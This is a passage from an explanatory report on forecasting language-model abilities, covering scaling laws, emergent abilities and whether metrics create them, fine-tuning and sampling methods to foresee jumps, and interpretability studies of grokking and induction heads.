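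The fitted floor also shows how closely such a law is tied to the training data. For one attempt per problem, $E$ was about 2, which means no amount of compute would take a Pythia-style model much above 14% on GSM8K. Yet the errors reported by Krajewski and colleagues imply that their largest models scored near 58% on it. Those models used about as much compute as the largest Pythia model, but a tenth of their training data was mathematics. The two teams also sampled answers differently, though the data probably explains most of the gap.

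In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the forecasts with a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes, 24 datasets and 66 tasks. For a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the model's probabilities on a sample of ordinary text, to predict the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. An S-shaped curve that predicts scores from loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true later losses, which a real forecaster would not have.

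A version of the network that received past scores but no information about loss achieved about 90% of the full network's improvement over the S-shaped curve. Probabilities for individual tokens supplied the other 10%, while the average loss added nothing. So once a developer has a task's early scores, the average loss does little to help predict later ones. The method covers only tasks in which the model chooses between given answers, and the developer must pay for the first fifth of a run before getting a forecast.

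In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a quantity that starts to change before the score does. They gave models complete worked solutions, generated in their experiments by stronger models, and recorded how well each model predicted each next token. One of their 80 measures was how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the tokens of a solution fairly well, so these measures can separate two models that both score zero.

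A new method was tested on a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. It used curves fitted to early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to predict the scores at about 18 times the compute. Its predictions missed by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the results varied widely between tasks, and the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag it missed by 0.3 points and the loss forecast missed by 9.4, while on ARC Easy it missed by 4.9 and the loss forecast by 0.1.

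### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Two-step forecasting assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, however they reached it. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence for this from three earlier studies, in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tended to score alike when they had the same pretraining loss. If that always held, a developer could fit the second curve on any convenient models and apply it to the next model.

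The relation between loss and task scores holds best when the models learned from the same data. The C4 and RedPajama models had different scores on CoQA at the same loss. The relation is weaker still across model families. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests and compared that ranking with one based on loss on web text. The correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A combination of their own measures reached 0.81 on tests that were not used to choose it. The 18 models had also gone through different kinds of post-training, which can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it better at predicting web pages.

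Pretraining compute is an even weaker guide to what an individual model can do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered results for about 7,000 models and found that scores varied widely among models with the same pretraining compute. In an extreme case, a model built on Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The first model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx". Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they mention leaked test questions as one possible explanation for such results.

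Because of this spread, they estimated a boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute, instead of a typical score. On four of six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to one period also worked for the next, with the share of newer models below it within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising. A related fit, by model size instead of compute, put the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on the hardest MATH problems at 3% for the earliest models in the data and 94% for the latest. Newer models of a given size often train on far more text, so some of that rise comes from extra compute. A boundary like this helps a buyer judge what a budget could achieve with current methods. It does not predict where below the boundary a particular model will land, and an advance in methods can make it obsolete.

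### What each study held fixed

The optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and test format the same at every scale, chose twelve popular benchmarks, dropped scores near chance and extrapolated less than sevenfold. Lourie and colleagues compared results across different data and formats, and counted every task, including those that small models could not do. Neither study used a random sample of abilities, so neither 39% nor an average error of 2 points predicts how performance on a new task will change with scale. Krajewski and colleagues warn that performance can still appear to jump suddenly on composite tasks or tasks scored by a threshold.

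The favourable conditions are largely ones that a developer can arrange and an outsider cannot.

| Condition | The model's developer | An outside forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data at every size | Can arrange this within one series of models | Often does not know what the data were |
| Same test format | Chooses the prompts, answer options and scoring | Often has to combine published scores from different formats |
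| Smaller runs close enough to the target | Can pay for runs at a hundredth of the compute | Sees mostly finished models, often with undisclosed compute |
| A measure that changes before the score does | Can read the model's probabilities on worked solutions | Often cannot obtain these probabilities |

OpenAI met most of these conditions when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval. An outsider, such as a regulator or a competitor, usually meets few of them when forecasting what a secretive company's next model will be able to do. Even a developer's old curves may no longer apply if it changes its data for the next generation, which is one of the main ways to improve a model.

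The developer of the patching model could use some of these methods. The 20,000 old flaws presumably come with the repairs programmers made, so the team could measure how much probability each small model assigns to those repairs, even if none of the models can write one yet. But the customer wants a 90% pass rate after months of reinforcement learning, and these forecasting laws come almost entirely from pretraining. In the closest precedent, a single experiment, Patel and colleagues followed one model through post-training and extrapolated their measures, but not the scores themselves, to nearly twice the training compute.

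## Do abilities appear suddenly, and could the jumps have been foreseen?

The most accurate forecasts of task scores start from small models that have already begun to improve at the task. For some abilities, forecasters have no such models to start from. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. As training compute increases, scores stay at the level of guessing and then climb well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have led forecasters to predict that the larger models would fail too.

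### The original claim

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives adding and subtracting three-digit numbers as one example. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every answer wrong, but the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train, did clearly better. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, up to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Google's PaLM beat chance at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a hundred times the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

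GPT-3's developers wrongly suspected that its flat scores on Word in Context came from the model's design or its training objective of predicting the next token. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the basic design and improved on those scores by using more compute.

The threshold also differed between model families. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about $10^{23}$ FLOP for the same arithmetic test, more than four times as much as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues therefore warned against treating the threshold as a fixed property of the ability, since better training data might lower it. They found that some prompting methods also became useful suddenly. Asking a model to write out its steps helped with mathematics problems only in models trained with at least about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a developer who tried the method on small models would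 have abandoned it.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the test gives a point only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

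$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{n}$$

The table shows what happens with ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.006 will probably score zero on a 100-question test, so it looks as if it cannot do the task at all.

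Taking logarithms makes this kind of jump disappear:

$$-\log(p^{n}) = n \times (-\log p)$$

The right-hand side is the loss per token multiplied by the length of the answer. If the loss on the answer's tokens follows a power law, so does the left-hand side, and a developer can extrapolate it. OpenAI used a law of the same form to forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. As the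 formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the approximation worked well enough here.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where many of the claimed jumps had been found. In Wei's hand-compiled list of these jumps, two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives a point only if the response exactly matches the right answer, and the other is the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. The 92% figure would mean less if researchers scored most of the tasks in one of these two ways anyway. In a more direct test, they looked at tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit.

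For the last test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. They produced the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was right.

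These tests show that scoring produced the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, but not that it produced every jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real emergent ones.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. But the improvement in loss did not let them predict at what scale the scores would rise.

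### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Customers usually need the whole answer to be correct. A patch with one wrong line in ten may leave the security flaw open, and an attacker's program with one mistake may not run. Giving partial credit for such answers can help developers foresee when patches will start to work, but the change is just as sudden for the people who use the patches.

Some jumps also remain when researchers give partial credit. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on twelve benchmarks with their pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems in each language, models of all sizes scored no better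 than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

On the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability showed the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts 0.7 on a wrong option and 0.1 on each of the others scores 1.32, while one that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. While their loss was above the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so the early improvement did not mean that they had begun to know the answers. A similar effect may account for part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo saw in LaMDA.

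For such exams, a model has to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions as well as the material. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a very similar format, was among the eight benchmarks with no threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the exams are harder than RACE, since each RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With the amount of training data held fixed, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters follows

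$$L(N) = E + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the floor and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If the ability appears once the loss reaches $\eta$, the smallest model that has it contains

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. A developer who knew $\eta$ could calculate this size in advance, though not very precisely. With $\alpha$ at 0.34, the value Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, a gap between $\eta$ and $E$ that is 10% smaller than expected makes the required model 36% larger.

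Developers learn $\eta$ only when a model crosses it, so Du and colleagues' result shows a pattern in past jumps but doesn't let developers predict where the next one will be. Nor can developers reuse the figure of 2.2 for their own models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens.

### The same recipe with different results

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size, because training several is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size with the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

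In one experiment, researchers trained models of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the training runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size for some random seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

For example, suppose that at five increasing model sizes, the chance that a training run produces the ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size might see failures at the first three sizes and successes at the last two, and conclude that the ability appears at the fourth. Another developer using the same recipe might see it first appear at the second. Both would report a sharp threshold, even though the chance rises gradually with size.

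Zhao and colleagues also found real thresholds. Single-layer models of any width never learned to add the longer numbers, even though they perfectly added numbers of the lengths seen in training. Successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a graph with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they measured each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups. On a counting task, average accuracy dropped over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving. This might explain some of the cases in the 46-task re-analysis where scores rose and fell as models improved.

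They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training these models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 different random starts for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they did not give their answers in the required form. When the share was 10%, some still failed this way, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. When it was above 20%, all 80 runs scored near or above the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so with a 10% share.

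Much of this difference concerned the form of the answer, and only the top of a finished model was random, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often a full-scale training run would miss an ability. It does show that a forecast may need to include both the chance that a run acquires the ability and how well it performs if it does. If the patching model had a two-in-three chance of learning to repair flaws, a developer with $20 million for a single run could not promise a model that repairs them, even with an accurate forecast of a successful run's score.

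### Predicting scores from other scores

Whether a jump is real is a separate question from whether anyone could have forecast it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to forecast performance on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities. Instead of training models, they used the published scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks.

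Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues used a statistical method called principal component analysis to compress each model's scores into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% on its own. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve for each new task:

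$$\log\frac{S}{1-S} = \beta_1 F_1 + \beta_2 F_2 + \beta_3 F_3 + c$$

$S$ is the model's score on the new task, $F_1$ to $F_3$ are its three numbers, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For two arithmetic tasks they used a stricter cutoff, because too many of the 47 had nearly perfect scores. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks and much better than those based on training compute. With this many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. They point out that earlier graphs often had only about five models spread over a very wide range of compute, which can make any steep curve look like a jump.

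They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves predicted the newer models' performance well, which is good evidence because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit models that did not yet exist.

However, the method predicts one score from a model's other scores, which are available only after training. A developer could forecast the three numbers before training, because they rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute within a single family of models, but this would again be a two-step forecast. The method also needs some models that do slightly better than chance, so it cannot forecast an ability that no existing model shows.

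### Bringing the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed that harder case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in still weaker ones. They could therefore observe the jump in models that would fail if only prompted, and use those results to estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning.

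They described a jump as a flat line followed by a rising one:

$$S = A\max(\eta_D - L,\, 0) + B$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the score at chance, and $A$ is the slope after the jump. The bend is at $\eta_D$, whose position depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$\eta_D = k(\log D)^{a} + c$$

After fitting the constants, they set $D$ to the small number of examples in a prompt. This gave the loss at which a model would show the ability without fine-tuning.

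Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, using saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model to forecast when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would rise above chance. For all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. They could forecast the jump on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the compute, but needed models with about half for CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

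These leads are short, and the standard for success was generous. By Hoffmann's published constants, a well-proportioned model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP would need about five times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. A forecast could therefore meet the standard and still misjudge the required compute by a larger factor than its lead, although many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with OpenAI's thousandfold lead in predicting GPT-4's programming scores, where smaller models had already begun to succeed.

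They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of its problems. They estimated that a model of the same kind would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

They also do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it may bring out an ability that the model already has but does not show. The second possibility matters when developers want to exclude an ability, because a model might seem unable to write attacks when testers only prompt it, then become able to after someone fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples.

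### Looking for very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that many small models that score zero can still succeed occasionally. They let a model keep trying each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. If it needed $K$ attempts to succeed $r$ times, they estimated its pass rate as $r/K$. This method can detect a success rate of one in tens of thousands, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

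They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. In the most accurate fits, they gave each problem its own curve, because models improve faster on some problems than on others. For problems the models solved too rarely, they used the models' loss on the correct answer to fill in the missing information. The table shows their forecasts for two series of models, trained on different data.

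| Task | Forecast pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract was the best of four results. The largest model used only about two and a half times the compute of the next largest, and it still failed more than 90% of the time on every task. The experiment is strong evidence that models can improve while their scores stay at zero, but weaker evidence that a developer can forecast when a model will become good enough to use.

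Hu and colleagues also found abilities that did not fit their law. They tested eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, pass rates improved faster and faster relative to the law as the models grew, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell whether the law fit.

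Hu and colleagues showed that if success at each step of a task follows the law, improvement on the whole task should slow down relative to the law. The easy steps improve quickly at first, but later progress depends on the hardest step. This contradicts a common explanation that abilities appear suddenly because a model fails at a task with several steps until it can do them all.

They suggest instead that a network may contain several methods of solving a problem. One works slightly better in small models, while another starts out worse but improves faster as models grow and eventually overtakes it. A curve based on two such methods fitted the results better, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show the network contains both. If it does, small models' scores may show hardly any sign of the method that will work better in larger ones.

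The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing often succeeds. More recently, researchers have looked for signs of progress that don't require any successes, such as the measures that Patel, Reddy and colleagues took from worked solutions in 2026.

### Three kinds of jump

GPT-3's arithmetic ability seemed to jump largely because of how researchers scored it. MMLU scores show a real threshold in some model families, even with partial credit, but Snell and colleagues could forecast it from models trained with about a quarter of the compute. Nobody in these studies successfully forecast performance on Hu's five accelerating tasks. In Zhao's addition experiment, a researcher can estimate the chance of success at each model size but cannot predict the result of the next training run.

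A score of zero doesn't show these differences. Suppose all ten small versions of the patching model fail on all 500 flaws. The developer should expect that result even if their true pass rate is one in 10,000. With 100,000 attempts per flaw, each model would succeed about ten times on a typical flaw, and the team could check whether the pass rates follow a law. That could take 50 million patches per model, which would cost $150 million at the customer's limit of $3 each. Small models are much cheaper to run, and the team could stop after the first success on each flaw, but the expense helps explain why developers don't routinely test this way.

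If even that many attempts produced no successes, the team could fine-tune the small models on old flaws and look for an earlier jump. It could also train several copies of one small model to see whether they all acquire the ability. If the improvement accelerated, or only some of the copies acquired the ability, the team would have no sound basis for promising a pass rate of 90%.

The same uncertainty affects the promise that the model will not be able to write attacks. If the small models never produce a working attack, even after fine-tuning, Snell's results give some reason to expect the same of a model with two to four times their compute, but very little reason to expect it of one with a thousand times as much.

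## Can studying the inside of a network show in advance what it will learn?

Forecasts based on compute, loss or early scores don't use information about a network's internal workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those workings to try to determine what computations the weights perform. When they can tie a computation to a particular part of the network, they call that part a circuit. If a circuit forms before the ability it supports shows up in tests, a developer could watch for the circuit to predict the ability. A developer who understood the circuit well enough might also be able to build it on purpose.

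### How a smooth total can hide separate steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for why total loss falls smoothly even when single abilities jump. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. The share of predictions that need the $k$th skill follows a power law:

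$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ only makes the shares add up to one. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that learning this skill cuts the loss on it from $b$ to $a$. A network with the first $n$ skills then has the loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law in the number of skills. The table works this out for an invented list of skills, with $\alpha = 1$ and $b-a = 1$. It also assumes that a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it.

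| Rank | Skill | Share of predictions that need it | Size of training set at which it appears | Loss above the floor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling common words | 61% | 1,600 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Closing quotation marks | 15% | 6,600 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Continuing a numbered list | 3.8% | 26,000 | 0.13 |
| 8 | Adding two-digit numbers | 0.95% | 105,000 | 0.071 |
| 16 | Spotting a missing length check in C code | 0.24% | 421,000 | 0.037 |

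Further down the list, each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the loss above the floor. Doubling the number of skills takes four times the data, so this loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the data. In general, the exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for data and, if every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $\alpha$ for model size. When the network learns the sixteenth skill, the total loss falls by only 0.0024, too little to notice on a graph, but the score on a test of that skill alone would jump.

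If this is right, an ability appears when the training text contains enough examples of it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast abilities by estimating how often each one would help predict the training text. The frequency is easy to estimate for closing quotation marks, but much harder for working out how hostile input reaches a security flaw, because a search for particular words won't find the passages where that ability helps.

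### Forecasting skills in an artificial world

Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity to show that the mechanism can work. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, and its position identifies which of 500 puzzles the network must solve. Each puzzle has its own three positions among the other 100 digits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If a puzzle uses positions 4, 19 and 73, and these hold 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". Knowing only two of the three digits doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer.

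The researchers made some puzzles much more common than others, again following a power law, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss over all 500 puzzles fell along a smooth power law. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which puzzles a small network learns.

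Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, turned this into a forecast. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two numbers, one for each layer of the network. While both are small, neither grows much, but growth in one speeds up growth in the other, so the skill stays weak for a long time and then rises quickly:

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta B^2 p_k S T}}$$

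$R_k(T)$ is the strength of the $k$th skill after training for time $T$, $S$ is its full strength, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is a constant. Because $p_k$ multiplies $T$, a skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.6, so the fifth skill should take about 13 times ($5^{1.6}$) as long to learn as the first.

Nam and colleagues set $B$ by watching a real two-layer network learn one puzzle. With no further fitting, the formula predicted when a network trained on five puzzles would learn each of them. They did the same for the amount of data and the size of the network, and found that a network needed about 800 examples of a puzzle and 4 neurons to learn it. At the frequencies they used, the training set would need about 1,350 examples in total for the network to learn the first puzzle and 17,700 for it to learn the fifth.

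This forecast covered abilities that had not yet appeared, and it was mostly accurate, although the networks took longer to master each puzzle fully than the formula implied. It worked because the researchers had chosen the skills and set their frequencies themselves, and because the skills did not interact, which the formula requires.

### Does language divide into skills like these?

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the theory implies, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills at once, but they admit that a smooth learning process with no separate skills might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

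"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to list a model's skills. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which weights training on each would adjust. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory holds, group sizes should fall with rank along a line with a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic graph. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and artificial data with a lot of noise produced similar-looking curves, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

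Other theories describe learning differently. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) implies that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, describe models as learning concepts from text, then basic skills from concepts, then advanced skills that require the basic ones. In that case, the frequency of an advanced skill would not be enough for a developer to predict when a model will learn it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, likewise say a main limitation is that the 500 puzzles are independent, since real skills often depend on one another and are spread across the network.

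A loss curve can be smooth whether a language model learns gradually or in separate steps, so researchers cannot tell from a smooth curve which is happening. They have to look at what forms inside the network, and they have done this most thoroughly in two cases.

### A network that adds with trigonometry

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the answers to these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

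By examining the weights, they worked out how the finished network finds the answer:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$.
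3. For every possible answer $c$, it calculates $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, 37. If all five frequencies count equally, 45 scores about 1.4 in total and 37 scores 5.

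This account has passed a more direct test than most explanations of trained networks have. Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output and measured the loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except those five reduced it by 70%.

They then went back through saved copies of the network and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them.

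| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on the five frequencies | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

The circuit was forming for about 8,000 epochs while the usual tests showed no progress. These measures could have revealed the coming ability, but only to someone who already knew the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. They also say they could not predict when the jump would happen.

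Knowing the circuit in one network may not help much with another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a measure that doesn't require a list of frequencies, because it tracks only whether a few frequencies come to dominate. It worked well for addition, but multiplication required a different measure.

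### Induction heads

The other case comes from language models. A transformer contains attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit of two heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. The first head has already marked each token with the one before it, so "D", the first token of "Dursley", carries the mark "Mrs". The second head, called the induction head, finds the token marked "Mrs" and makes that token, "D", more probable as the next one. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

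Models predict text better as they read more of it, which Olsson and colleagues call in-context learning. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, in models of many sizes. The change in in-context learning was large enough to make a visible bump in the total loss, which is rare for a single ability.

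The models also got worse at some predictions, as one would expect if they had started to copy. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", which the models were worse at predicting after the jump.

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by changing the transformer's design. A one-layer transformer normally cannot form the two-step circuit that induction heads rely on, and it shows no jump. The researchers let each head match on the previous token as well as the current one, which makes the circuit possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run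 this removal test on their largest models, where the evidence is a correlation based on as few as 15 copies of each model saved during training. They note that other mechanisms may have formed in those models at the same time.

Researchers can now predict when this circuit will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of passages per update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens per passage), and fitted

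$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear. With passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and 410 million for a batch of 512. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. That figure seems to describe the fit to runs that also supplied the constants, so it is not the same as a test on new runs. Still, a developer can calculate $N$ before training starts.

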